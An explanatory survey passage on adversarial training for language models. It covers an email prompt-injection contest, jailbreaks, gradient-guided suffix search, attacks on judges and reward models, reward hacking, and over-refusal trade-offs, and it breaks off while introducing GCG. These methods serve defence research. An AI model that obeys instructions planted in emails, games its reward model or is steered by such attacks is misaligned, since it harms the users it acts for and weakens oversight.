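# Adversarial data generation and adversarial training for aligned language models

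## The basic notions of adversarial training

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model more reliable by training it on inputs chosen to make it fail. A large language model fails when it breaks a stated requirement, for example by revealing a password it should keep secret, giving help it should refuse, or following an instruction planted in a web page. A model is aligned with a requirement when its outputs meet it. Adversarial data generation is the search for inputs that make the model break the requirement. The survey *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu et al., 2023) treats the problem as a mismatch between the inputs a model sees in training, which are mostly harmless, and those it may receive in use. Adversarial training reduces this mismatch by adding adversarial inputs to the training data.

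### A hidden instruction in an email

Suppose an office worker asks an assistant that can send email to summarise her two most recent emails. The second is from a stranger, but it reads like a hurried note from a colleague and asks for a confirmation message to be sent to an outside address. If the assistant sends that message instead of just summarising the email, the stranger has used her account without logging in to it.

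Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) built a public contest around this situation, *LLMail-Inject*, with a simulated user, a simulated mailbox and 839 participants who wrote the stranger's email. The *criterion* is the stated requirement that the model's output or action should meet. Here, it is to do what the user asked and to ignore instructions inside the emails. An *adversarial input* is one that somebody picks because it makes the model violate a criterion that it meets on ordinary inputs. The definition mentions ordinary inputs because an assistant that sent messages at random would violate the criterion without being attacked. The *attacker* is the person, search procedure or model that produces adversarial inputs, and the *defender* is the model that has to withstand them.

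A *threat model* specifies what the attacker can see and change, and what counts as success. In the contest, attackers could change the subject line and body of one email. They knew the user's request and how the defences generally worked, but not the system prompt (the application's standing instructions to the model) or the exact name of the email tool, and they never saw the assistant's reply. After each attempt they learned which objectives it had met, and there was no penalty for failure. To succeed, an email had to reach the model, get past any detector, and trigger the tool with the right address and content. The attacks were *adaptive*, meaning that attackers could design them against the particular defence under test and revise them when they failed.

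The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attack succeeds, and it depends heavily on what is counted. Of the 208,095 distinct prompts in the contest, about 29,000 (14 per cent) made an assistant call the tool correctly, but only about 3,000 (1.4 per cent) also evaded the defences. Counting by test case would give the share of scenarios that anyone broke, which could be far higher on the same data because hundreds of people were trying. ASR also depends on which attacks are used. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had an ASR below 5 per cent on older benchmarks, but 32 per cent when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed their contestants' emails against it.

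### The min-max objective

Training needs a number to push down. This number is the *loss*, written $L$, which is high when the model does badly on an example. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small over examples drawn from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$, where $x$ is an input and $y$ the correct answer:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

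The standard statement of the adversarial version comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who trace objectives of this shape back to the statistician Abraham Wald:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the threat model permits. The inner step is an attack that holds the weights fixed and finds the permitted input with the highest loss. The outer step then changes the weights to lower the loss on that input. The two steps repeat because the new weights may have a different worst input.

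An example with invented losses shows how this differs from minimising the average loss. The user wants a summary of an email, and the threat model permits three versions of it: A contains no instruction, B contains a blunt order, and C contains the same order disguised as a colleague's note. The trainer can choose between two updates to the weights, P and Q.

| | A: harmless | B: blunt order | C: disguised order | Average | Highest |
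|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current weights | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| After update P | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| After update Q | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Minimizing the average loss favors P, which lowers the average to 0.7 but leaves the model slightly worse on C, the version a competent attacker would send. In real mail nearly everything is version A, which would favor P even more. The min-max objective favors Q. Its inner step selects C, which has the highest loss at 1.8, and its outer step reduces that loss to 0.8. Version B now has the highest loss, at 1.0, so the next inner step selects B. This is the basic reason to generate new attack data as the model improves, since another batch of disguised orders would train the model on a weakness that is no longer its worst.

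Update Q also raises the loss on the harmless email from 0.4 to 0.6. If the summaries get worse as a result, the model may lose *benign utility*, the share of ordinary, unattacked tasks that it completes. If it starts refusing or abandoning legitimate tasks, the problem is called *over-refusal*. Either problem affects the objective only when the harmless input has the highest loss.

If the loss is small at its true maximum over $\mathcal{S}$, it is small everywhere in $\mathcal{S}$, so a low value of the objective would guarantee that no permitted attack works. This guarantee holds only if the inner search finds the maximum, and only for attacks in $\mathcal{S}$. Both conditions are harder to meet when the attacker is a trained model. In *self-play*, training updates the attacker and defender together, each against the other, and the attacker may undergo *mode collapse*, narrowing to a few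 strategies that it repeats in different words. The defender then becomes very good at resisting attacks from only a small part of $\mathcal{S}$.

### Origins in image classification

The method grew out of a puzzle about image classifiers: changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could flip the predicted label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the cause was mostly arithmetic. Take a unit that adds up $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. Shift every input by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, and the sum moves by $\epsilon m n$. No single pixel has changed by more than $\epsilon$, yet the total grows with the number of pixels. Neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them, which gives a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

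$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss. Earlier attacks had needed a computationally intensive optimisation for each image. The attack by Goodfellow and colleagues needed only this gradient, so they could generate new adversarial images against the current weights throughout training. They trained on an equal mix of the loss on clean images and the loss on attacked ones. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the error rate on adversarial images fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, and the error rate on clean digits also fell slightly. The network's average confidence on the adversarial images it still misclassified was 81.4 per cent.

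A single gradient step turned out to be a weak attack. Mądry and colleagues found that when the permitted changes were large, networks trained against the one-step method overfitted to its images and had no robustness to projected gradient descent, a stronger attack that takes many small steps and returns to the permitted set after each. They ran this attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, and for a given image the runs ended at nearly the same loss. They took this as evidence that the attack comes close to the worst input that any gradient-based method could find.

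Training against it gave a digit classifier 98.8 per cent accuracy on clean images and 89.3 per cent under the strongest attack tried. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the figures were 87.3 and 45.8 per cent, while ordinary training could reach 95.2 per cent on clean photographs. The loss of accuracy on clean inputs, illustrated with invented figures in the table above, therefore did occur in practice, at least on the harder dataset. The digit classifier's accuracy also dropped sharply when the changes to the images were slightly larger than those used in training.

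### What changes with text

An attacker can change each number in an image by any amount, but a language model's input consists of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, with nothing halfway between one token and another. A gradient can suggest which substitution would raise the loss, but the attacker still has to try real tokens, or search without gradients by rewriting the text.

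A deeper problem is defining the permitted set for text. For images, $\mathcal{S}$ limits how far any pixel may move, and within that limit a 7 remains a 7, so the trainer can copy the correct label from the original picture. Text has no such distance, because adding the single word "not" reverses an instruction, while translating a paragraph changes every word and may preserve the meaning. Ji and colleagues separate perturbation-based adversarial training, which uses small changes to normal inputs, from unrestricted adversarial training, which admits any input that fools the model, including one written from scratch. The email contest was unrestricted, since contestants could type whatever they liked. The evidence from 100,000 restarts concerned small neighbourhoods of single images, so it gives no reason to believe that a search through all possible emails has come near the worst one.

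Then there is the output. A digit has one correct label, but a summary of two emails has thousands of acceptable wordings, and comparing the model's answer with a single reference $y$ would punish most of them. The loss has to come from scoring the output against the criterion, often with a *judge*, a model that scores whether an output meets a criterion. Abdelnabi and colleagues avoided the difficulty by defining success as a tool call with particular arguments, which a program can check. For a language model the objective might then read

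$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{x\in\mathcal{S}(c)}\ \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[V(o,c)\big]\Big],$$

where $c$ is a task, $\mathcal{S}(c)$ the set of inputs that the attacker may produce around it, $o$ an output that the model $\pi_\theta$ samples, and $V$ a score that is high when the output violates the criterion. The inner expectation is there because the same email can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

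### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Most work on attacks against language models concerns jailbreaking or prompt injection, and people often confuse the two terms. The programmer Willison (2024) complained on his blog that he kept seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking. The distinction matters for training because the model's right response to each is different.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse. The attacker is the user, and the model should decline the harmful part of the request. A *prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow a lower-priority or untrusted instruction. It is indirect when the text sits in a web page, email or file that the model reads, as in the contest. In that case the user is the victim, and the model should ignore the planted instruction and finish the task she asked for, such as writing a summary.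 If the model instead refuses whenever an email looks suspicious, it blocks the theft but leaves her task undone, which is enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt her work.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes attacks by what the attacker controls. Jailbreaks need *query access*, the ability to send prompts to the model. Indirect injections need *resource control*, the ability to alter material that the model will take in while it runs. Direct prompt injection falls between the two. The user writes it, as with a jailbreak, but the aim is to override higher-priority instructions, such as the system prompt. A message can be both a jailbreak and a direct prompt injection, for example when a user tries to talk the model into giving medical advice that an application's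 system prompt forbids. The right response to such a message is to keep to the system prompt and help with whatever it still allows.

### Red-teaming and random augmentation

*Red-teaming* is structured testing, often by adversarial methods, to find flaws in a system. It can use the same attacks as adversarial training, but red-teaming for evaluation leaves the weights unchanged and produces a measurement or a list of failures. The email contest was red-teaming for evaluation. Between its two phases, the organisers strengthened the defences around the assistant, for instance with a blocklist of first-phase attacks and their paraphrases, but they did not train the assistant on those attacks. If they had, replaying the same emails would no longer have measured its robustness to unseen attacks.

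Random data augmentation also trains the model on altered copies of ordinary examples, such as shifted images or, for text, paraphrases and typing errors. These alterations are usually ones that the trainer expects to occur in use. Adversarial training instead uses inputs that would seldom occur by chance, chosen because they make the model fail. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether random noise could serve the same purpose by training networks on noisy images of handwritten digits. They used two kinds of noise, with the same limit on each pixel as the attack. The networks' error rates on adversarial images were 86.2 and 90.4 per cent, about the same as with no special training. They attribute this to random pixel changes mostly cancelling out when the network adds them up, whereas an attacker chooses every change to push the total in the harmful direction. No equally simple calculation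 applies to text, but random changes can be expected to help little there too, because a thousand random paraphrases of harmless emails may never include one that asks the assistant to send something.

### An early proposal for alignment

The contest and the image experiments attack the model that does the task, whereas *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind research agenda, proposed attacking the model that scores its behaviour. A user gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, a *reward model* learns from the feedback to predict what the user wants, and the agent trains to obtain high scores from the reward model. The agent may find behaviour that scores well but that the user would reject, which researchers call reward hacking. Ji and colleagues later described this as an adversarial problem, because the optimisation that trains the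 agent can itself act as an attacker on the reward model.

Leike and colleagues suggested deliberately searching for such behaviour by training agents to discover weaknesses in the reward model, along with the smallest change that leads to an unacceptable outcome. The user would review the failures and add them to the feedback data, and the reward model would be trained on the enlarged set. This is the min-max pattern with the reward model as defender. The proposal is three short paragraphs long and includes no experiment. Leike and colleagues named two obstacles. First, there was no rigorous general definition of an adversarial perturbation, which is why they wanted to search for failures of any kind. Second, the extra feedback might be too expensive to collect, even if the method worked. A person has to confirm each failure because the reward model's own score is in doubt.

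## How a written criterion becomes a score to minimise

Leike and colleagues wanted a person to confirm every failure because they did not trust the reward model's score. The same doubt applies to any automatic scorer. A criterion starts as a sentence, such as "never reveal the PIN", and someone has to turn it into the score $V$ before training can use it. The attacker tries to raise $V$, and the defender learns to lower it. The attacker's search finds outputs that $V$ scores wrongly as readily as it finds real misbehaviour by the defender, so a scorer that is good enough for ordinary testing may not be good enough for adversarial training.

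### Five ways to score an output

The scorer that takes the least compute is a program that checks the output. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) used such checks when training an attack-writing model at OpenAI, for rules such as "never reveal a PIN" and "return text in a fixed format". A program scores the same output the same way every time, but it applies the rule literally. If the PIN is 4821 and the program searches for that string, it misses a reply that spells out the digits in words and flags an unrelated sum that comes to 4821.

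Whether a reply gives real help with a crime depends on its meaning, which a string search cannot detect, so the usual scorer for such criteria is a judge model. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human majority votes on 596 outputs from HarmBench, a standard benchmark of harmful requests. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 (the share of flagged outputs that people also called harmful) and a recall of 0.974 (the share of harmful outputs that it flagged). Three general chat models, prompted to act as judges, had precision between 0.81 and 0.94 but recall between 0.06 and 0.65. At those rates, for every 100 harmful outputs, the classifier would flag about 117 outputs and the least sensitive chat model would flag six or seven.

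A rubric that scores degrees of violation lets the attacker tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt, which a yes-or-no verdict does not. For jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues used rubrics that measure how close the output comes to a maximally harmful answer. The typical error in a rubric is a misplaced boundary between harmless and harmful replies, and published scales put that boundary in different places. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a framework for finding and repairing safety failures, uses a scale from 0 to 5 and counts everything above 0 as unsafe, including a vague reply with no usable guidance. The human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used a scale from 1 to 5 on which harm began at 3, so a reply that seemed to engage but avoided helping counted as harmless. They also marked replies that willingly gave useless instructions as harmful, whereas the upper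 levels of the ARES scale depend on whether somebody could carry the instructions out.

A reward model learns its score from pairs of answers in which a person has picked the better one. Training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_\ell)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred, $y_\ell$ the other one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. High numbers are good here, so $V$ is the reward with its sign reversed. A reward model can capture preferences that nobody has managed to write down as a rule, but its scores are unreliable on answers unlike the ones people compared. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found that leading reward models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle.

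The remaining option needs no second model. It uses a prompt for which people have already labelled a good answer and a bad one, and compares the probabilities the defender assigns to them. If rewording the prompt makes the bad answer more probable relative to the good one, the rewording counts as an effective attack. However, the score covers only those two answers. The defender may write a different one, and the score doesn't measure whether that answer is harmful.

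### Adversarial Preference Learning

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, built a complete training method on this kind of score. Their data were 42,537 prompts from a public collection about harmlessness, each with a preferred answer $y^{+}$ and a rejected answer $y^{-}$. An attacker model rewrites a prompt $x$ as $x'$. How far a model $\pi$ then leans towards the bad answer is

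$$g_{\pi}(x')=\log\pi(y^{-}\mid x')-\log\pi(y^{+}\mid x'),$$

and the rewrite earns

$$R(x')=g_{\text{def}}(x')-\alpha\,g_{\text{ref}}(x').$$

The first term is for the defender. The second is for a reference model, a frozen copy of the defender from before training, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the second term to subtract. Suppose both models make the bad answer $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as probable as the good one. With $\alpha=0$ the rewrite scores 2. With $\alpha=1$ it scores 0, because the defender does no worse than the reference. With $\alpha=0.2$, the setting Wang and colleagues preferred, it scores 1.6.

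In each round they sampled 1,024 prompts, had the attacker write eight versions of each, and scored them all. The attacker then trained to prefer its highest-scoring version to its lowest-scoring one, and the defender trained to prefer the good answer to the bad one on the highest-scoring version. Both updates used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred text in a pair relative to the rejected text, measured against the reference model. With $\alpha=1$ the score and the defender's loss are two forms of the same quantity:

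$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(x')=-\log\sigma\big(-\beta R(x')\big),$$

with $\beta$ a positive constant. The version with the highest score is then also the one with the highest loss, as the min-max objective requires. But the defender starts out identical to the reference model, so at $\alpha=1$ every version scores exactly zero in the first round and the attacker has nothing to learn from. This may be part of the reason why $\alpha=1$ gave the worst results of the six values they tried.

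The main experiment trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small open model. The first four rows of the table give the attack success rate (ASR), which is the percentage of HarmBench test cases in which a classifier labelled the output harmful. The last row gives the percentage of 250 harmless requests that the model refused.

| | Original model | DPO, no attacker | Attacker scored by a reward model | Attacker scored by the defender's preference |
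|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 56.25 | 32.50 | 22.50 | 11.25 |
| Requests reworded by a model | 46.25 | 33.00 | 23.25 | 16.00 |
| Reworded, with successful examples to copy | 43.75 | 33.75 | 22.50 | 23.75 |
| Suffixes found by gradient-guided search | 67.50 | 58.75 | 48.75 | 41.25 |
| Harmless requests refused | 20.00 | 29.33 | 38.44 | 40.89 |

The method made the model harder to attack, although gradient-guided suffixes still worked in two cases out of five. It also doubled refusals of harmless requests, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation, so ASR may have fallen partly because the model refuses more of everything. The changes were smaller on Llama-3-8B, which already had safety training. Its ASR fell from 16.25 to 13.75 per cent for suffixes and from 17.50 to 6.25 per cent for reworded requests with examples.

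Wang and colleagues also claim that scoring by the defender's own preference is better than scoring by a reward model, because there is no outside scorer to exploit. The evidence for this is weaker. In a further test on 60 prompts, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 83.33 per cent of cases when training used the defender's preference and 76.67 per cent when it used the reward model, a difference of four prompts. Of the six values of $\alpha$, only 0.2 beat the reward model on this measure.

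Removing the outside scorer does not prevent all cheating. The labels belong to the original prompt, and the published algorithm does not check that a rewrite keeps that prompt's meaning. If the attacker turns a dangerous question into an innocent one that the "bad" answer happens to suit, the rewrite scores highly, and training pushes the defender towards an answer that no longer fits. This is one possible source of the extra refusals, though we cannot tell from the table how often it happened.

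### A community's values as the criterion

Large sets of labelled answers exist for harmlessness, but not for whether a model keeps to the values of the community that built it. *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025), a white paper from Sentient, considers this second criterion. Sentient wants communities to own and govern AI models, and the paper's first example is Dobby, a pair of models fine-tuned from Llama to favour personal freedom, libertarian values and cryptocurrency.

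They distinguish two kinds of attacker. The first has the model's weights and retrains it towards other values. They propose to counter this with a contract that carries a financial penalty, enforced with hidden marks in the model that reveal its origin. The second can only send prompts, for instance by asking a pro-cryptocurrency model to play somebody who has lost their savings and to denounce Bitcoin in that role. They propose adversarial training against this second attacker. The community writes its values in a form that both people and language models can interpret, and a judge model measures how far an output deviates from them. That measurement guides the design of new adversarial examples while the model is still training.

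Oh and colleagues do not specify the scoring judge, its scale or how a deviation becomes a new example. They describe Dobby as steadfast under prompts but report no measurements of its robustness to them. They consider only general-purpose attacks, and exclude attacks that a search procedure optimises against the particular model because, they say, these need thousands of queries. Volunteers submitted more than 200,000 distinct prompts to Abdelnabi and colleagues' contest, so thousands of queries are not much of an obstacle when attempts are free.

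### When a high score shows misalignment

A high violation score is evidence of misalignment only if the criterion describes what people want, the score measures the criterion, the threat model permits the input, and the high score does not come from grading noise. Any of these conditions can fail on its own.

Dobby's pro-cryptocurrency value shows how a written criterion can itself be at fault. Suppose a user asks whether to move her pension into a coin whose founder has just disappeared with the funds. A frank warning would deviate from the written value, and a judge that applied the value faithfully would report the deviation. Most members of the community would presumably still want her warned, so training on that score would make the model worse by their own standards. A more accurate judge would not help, because the fault is in the criterion. The criterion may also reflect some members'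 wishes more than others', since Oh and colleagues plan to weight members' opinions by their financial stake.

In an example from the appendix to *GPT-Red*, a system prompt forbids emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the user asks, in Chinese, for a reply in Chinese. The grading program records any such reply as a violation, although the request is ordinary and the rule was probably meant for emojis. Wallace and colleagues call this an edge case and report that their attacker models commonly exploit such ambiguities. A defender trained on this score would learn to refuse Chinese speakers, or answer them in English, whenever a system prompt bans emojis.

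In a similar example from the same appendix, the system prompt requires valid JSON, whose brackets must match, and the attacker asks for an object nested at least 50 levels deep. The defender loses count and the brackets do not match. Here the grader is right, because the operator did not get valid JSON. But the defender failed because it counted poorly, not because it put the user's wishes above the operator's rule, so training it to respect the system prompt more firmly would not fix the problem.

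The threat model matters because some inputs should change what the model does. Wallace and colleagues let the attacker alter one tool response or a few unprivileged files, but not files such as AGENTS.md, where a user leaves standing instructions for a coding agent. If the attacker could write to that file, the defender would obey the new text and the scorer would record a successful attack, even though the user wants the agent to obey the file. Wallace and colleagues also require any image the attacker substitutes to preserve the facts needed to answer the user's question, since otherwise the defender would fail for lack of information.

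Grading noise matters most when real failures are rare. When Wallace and colleagues replayed a set of human-written injections against GPT-5.6, the grader recorded one success, which a person inspected and found to be a grading error. Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless outputs, an attacker that samples 100 independent outputs has a 63 per cent chance ($1-0.99^{100}$) of recording at least one success even if all 100 are harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* shows that such errors produced much of the apparent success of Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to a prompt, tries up to 10,000 versions, and keeps the output that a judge rates most harmful.

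The same study collected human labels for 6,642 outputs that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22 per cent (the paper's text attaches its percentages to the wrong groups). Four other judges, tested on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. These cases were unusually hard because they had all already triggered a judge, and accuracy on ordinary outputs is probably much higher. But an attacker that trains against a judge produces this kind of output, so the lower accuracy is the relevant figure for adversarial training.

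Both *A Coin Flip for Safety* and *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommend multiplying a reported ASR by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but does nothing about misses. The full correction is

$$\text{true successes}=\text{reported successes}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}},$$

and for the judge with a recall of 0.06, correcting for precision alone would still leave 94 of every 100 real successes uncounted. In training the two errors do different damage. A false alarm teaches the defender to avoid a legitimate answer, while a miss leaves a working attack out of the data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared judges on 100 prompts and responses, about half of them jailbreaks, and found one that missed 74 per cent of the jailbreaks and another with a false-positive rate of 23 per cent. It settled on the judge with the fewest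 false positives, accepting that this might understate every attack. That choice suits a trainer who worries about over-refusal, but it leaves more successful attacks untreated.

### Validity filters and targeted violations

A validity filter gives any invalid attack a reward of zero. Wallace and colleagues use programs and judge models to check, for example, that an injected tool response has the expected format and length. For jailbreaks, they add a filter against attacks that already contain the forbidden content and request only a superficial change, such as a translation. Without this filter, an attacker could paste in dangerous instructions, ask for them in French, and get a high rubric score for an output that gives the user nothing materially new. Another filter rejects attacks that do not look like plausible conversations with a user.

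Each filter shrinks the set $\mathcal{S}$ of inputs on which the defender trains. A translation can help somebody who cannot read the original, but a company may well want its model to decline to provide it. The plausibility filter would probably also remove the strings of odd tokens that gradient-guided searches produce, which a real attacker can send. Liang and colleagues filter for a different reason. They keep only prompts that a safety classifier labels harmful, because a reply to a harmless prompt is not evidence that the model should have refused.

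It also matters whether the attacker needs a particular result. In a *targeted* violation, the attacker chooses the outcome in advance, such as a message sent to a given address. An *untargeted* violation is any breach of the rules. Wallace and colleagues train on both. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran a targeted contest, where success required a tool call with exactly the right arguments, which is unlikely to happen through a grading fluke. The Chinese reply and the broken JSON would both count as untargeted violations, because any output that the grader marks as a violation is a success. Untargeted attacks therefore cover more kinds of failure, but their scores need closer inspection.

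### Hardening the scorer

Filters remove invalid inputs, but the scorer can still be wrong about a valid one. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* used a gradient-guided search on the specialised classifier's open weights to reverse its verdict on 21 of 30 harmful outputs that it had confidently caught. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that judges can be manipulated whether they score one answer or compare two, though results varied widely by judge model and prompt.

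Bukharin and colleagues treat the reward model as the defender, as Leike and colleagues had suggested in 2018, and avoid the cost of having people confirm each failure by bringing in a second reward model. They train an attacker to write answers that the target model $R_1$ likes and the other model $R_2$ does not:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

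The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to ordinary answers to the prompt. The constant $C$ is large enough that an answer below the threshold always earns less than one above it, and $\lambda$, usually greater than 1, sets how much a low score from the other model counts. The attacker's answers are kept if they score above the threshold and the two models disagree on them far more than on ordinary answers.

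They tested the attack on 128 prompts, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. For every prompt, the attack found an answer that the target model rated above average and the stand-in rated more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Each rival method did this on fewer than 2 per cent of the prompts. Against three large published reward models, the attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, with people or language models judging which answer was worse.

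To repair the reward model, the researchers paired each adversarial answer, labelled as rejected, with an above-average ordinary answer, labelled as preferred. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. When they used the repaired reward models to train language models, training ran for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. This is stronger evidence that the repair worked than resistance to the attack that produced the added data.

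The method treats disagreement between reward models as a sign of poor quality, but this holds only at the extremes. The correlation between disagreement and quality was $-0.05$ among ordinary answers and $-0.70$ among the attacker's answers. Errors that both reward models share produce no disagreement, so nothing steers the search toward them.

ARES, a method from Liang and colleagues, repairs both the reward model and the language model, because a better reward model does not by itself change a language model that already misbehaves. A model called the Safety Mentor combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a harmful request that sounds legitimate, and writes one harmful and one safe answer to it. A judge scores the language model's own reply, and the reward model scores the two prepared answers. If only the reward model fails, the case goes into its training data. If only the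 language model fails, the prompt goes into the language model's training data. If both fail, the case is used for both. The reward model is trained first, to correct its mistakes before the language model learns from its scores.

They applied this to the small language model Qwen3-1.7B, using a 4-billion-parameter reward model and 4,000 discovered failures. The share of HarmBench replies that the judge scored as completely safe rose from 75 to 95 per cent, while wrongful refusals rose from 7 to 10 per cent. With the same two-stage training on 10,800 general-purpose safety examples, the share of completely safe replies was 88 per cent. The reward model's accuracy rose from 78.7 to 94.8 per cent on a difficult set of requests that a model should decline, but fell from 95.2 to 93.4 per cent on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

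Repairing the reward model seems to have contributed to this. When Liang and colleagues trained the language model on 3,000 of their prompts but left the reward model unchanged, the HarmBench figure was 86 per cent. When they repaired both models, 2,000 samples were enough to reach 91 per cent.

The repair did not include the judge, which picked out the failures at the start and measured safety at the end. Three security researchers checked the judge on 100 outputs and agreed with all of its safe verdicts and 96 per cent of its unsafe ones, but those outputs came from the discovery phase, before the repair changed how the model writes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* identifies such a change of model as one cause of unreliable judging. A second search, on the repaired system, found failures in 4.3 per cent of attempts, down from 63.5 per cent. That figure applies to single-message requests in fluent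 prose, and Liang and colleagues state that they did not design ARES to resist optimised suffixes.

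## How adversarial inputs are found

A different kind of search might have found failures in the repaired model that Liang and colleagues' search missed. The min-max objective requires the worst permitted input, but nobody can compute that for text, so trainers use the worst input that a search finds within a budget. Some searches use only the defender's replies to messages (*black-box* access), while others also use its weights (*white-box* access). A developer has its own model's weights, so its choice of search for training usually depends on cost. Each search finds its own kind of input, and a defender trained on one kind may stay vulnerable to another.

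### Human writers and prompted models

Human writers need only black-box access, and they can invent tricks that no program would try. Their prompts are easy to reuse. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) tested several attacks on the small open model Llama-3-8B, using 40 HarmBench requests. An existing collection of human-written jailbreaks succeeded on 82.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 67.5 per cent for the best automated attack.

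In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) argued that the cost of human writers limits the number and variety of test cases, so they had a language model write them instead. In the simplest version, the researcher describes the kind of question wanted and the model generates many. The target chatbot answers each question, and a classifier flags the offensive replies. Using methods of this kind, the team found tens of thousands of offensive replies from a 280-billion-parameter chatbot. By changing the instructions to the question-writing model, they also found cases where the chatbot leaked private training data or gave out real people's phone numbers as its own.

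Each test case takes one generated question, one reply and one run of the classifier, and the inputs are fluent, ordinary questions. But plain sampling doesn't use the results of earlier tests, so the thousandth question is no more likely to cause a failure than the first. If one question in 10,000 causes a failure, finding each failure takes about 10,000 questions. Perez and colleagues therefore also tried methods that use the classifier's scores, including reinforcement learning.

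### Reusing the best prompts as examples

The least complicated way to use the scores is to show the question-writing model the prompts that have worked best so far. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, extended a method of this kind from Perez and colleagues. He wanted to compare small language models, of 124 million parameters, that he had trained in different ways. His search begins with a pool of prompts written by people and repeats three steps:

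1. Give each new prompt $a$ a score $u(a)$, the average violation score of the target model's replies to it.
2. Draw four prompts from the pool, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(u(a)/\beta)$.
3. Show these four to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, as examples, ask it for text likely to cause the same failure, and add 20 new samples to the pool.

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the search favours high-scoring prompts. If $\beta$ were 0.1, a prompt that scored 0.5 would be about 20 times as likely to become an example as one that scored 0.2. A smaller $\beta$ makes the search rely more on prompts that have already succeeded, but the new prompts then resemble the old ones.

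Korbak ran ten rounds, which added 200 prompts to the pool in total, and repeated the whole search ten times for each model and criterion. The criteria were toxicity, leaked personal data and coding style. The toxicity score was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply was toxic. The personal-data score was the number of items of personal data per character of output, and the coding-style score was the number of breaches of the Python style guide PEP 8 per character, both counted by programs. The personal-data scorer also counted the names of people, places and organisations, so a prompt that drew a list of cities would presumably have scored as a leak. Only the scorer, the starting prompts and the instruction to InstructGPT have to change between criteria.

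The average score of the pool rose over the ten rounds and showed no clear sign of levelling off. Since no prompt leaves the pool, the newest prompts must have scored above the average. On personal data, a model trained with feedback throughout pretraining took ten rounds to reach the violation score that a model given feedback only at the end reached after one. Korbak used the prompts only to test models. A trainer could use such a pool as training data, but a fixed pool would probably soon be out of date, because the search was still finding higher-scoring prompts when it stopped.

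### Gradient-guided token search

A trainer with the defender's weights can compute which changes to a prompt would do most damage. The standard method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. The attacker takes a harmful request $x$, fixes a harmful reply $y^{-}$ as the target (usually just its opening words), and looks for a suffix $s$ of $k$ tokens that makes the target most probable:

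$$\hat{s}=\arg\max_{s\in\mathcal{V}^{k}}\ \log\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x\oplus s),$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary and $\oplus$ joins the two texts. With 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, a suffix of 20 tokens can take about $10^{90}$ forms, so trying them all is out of the question.

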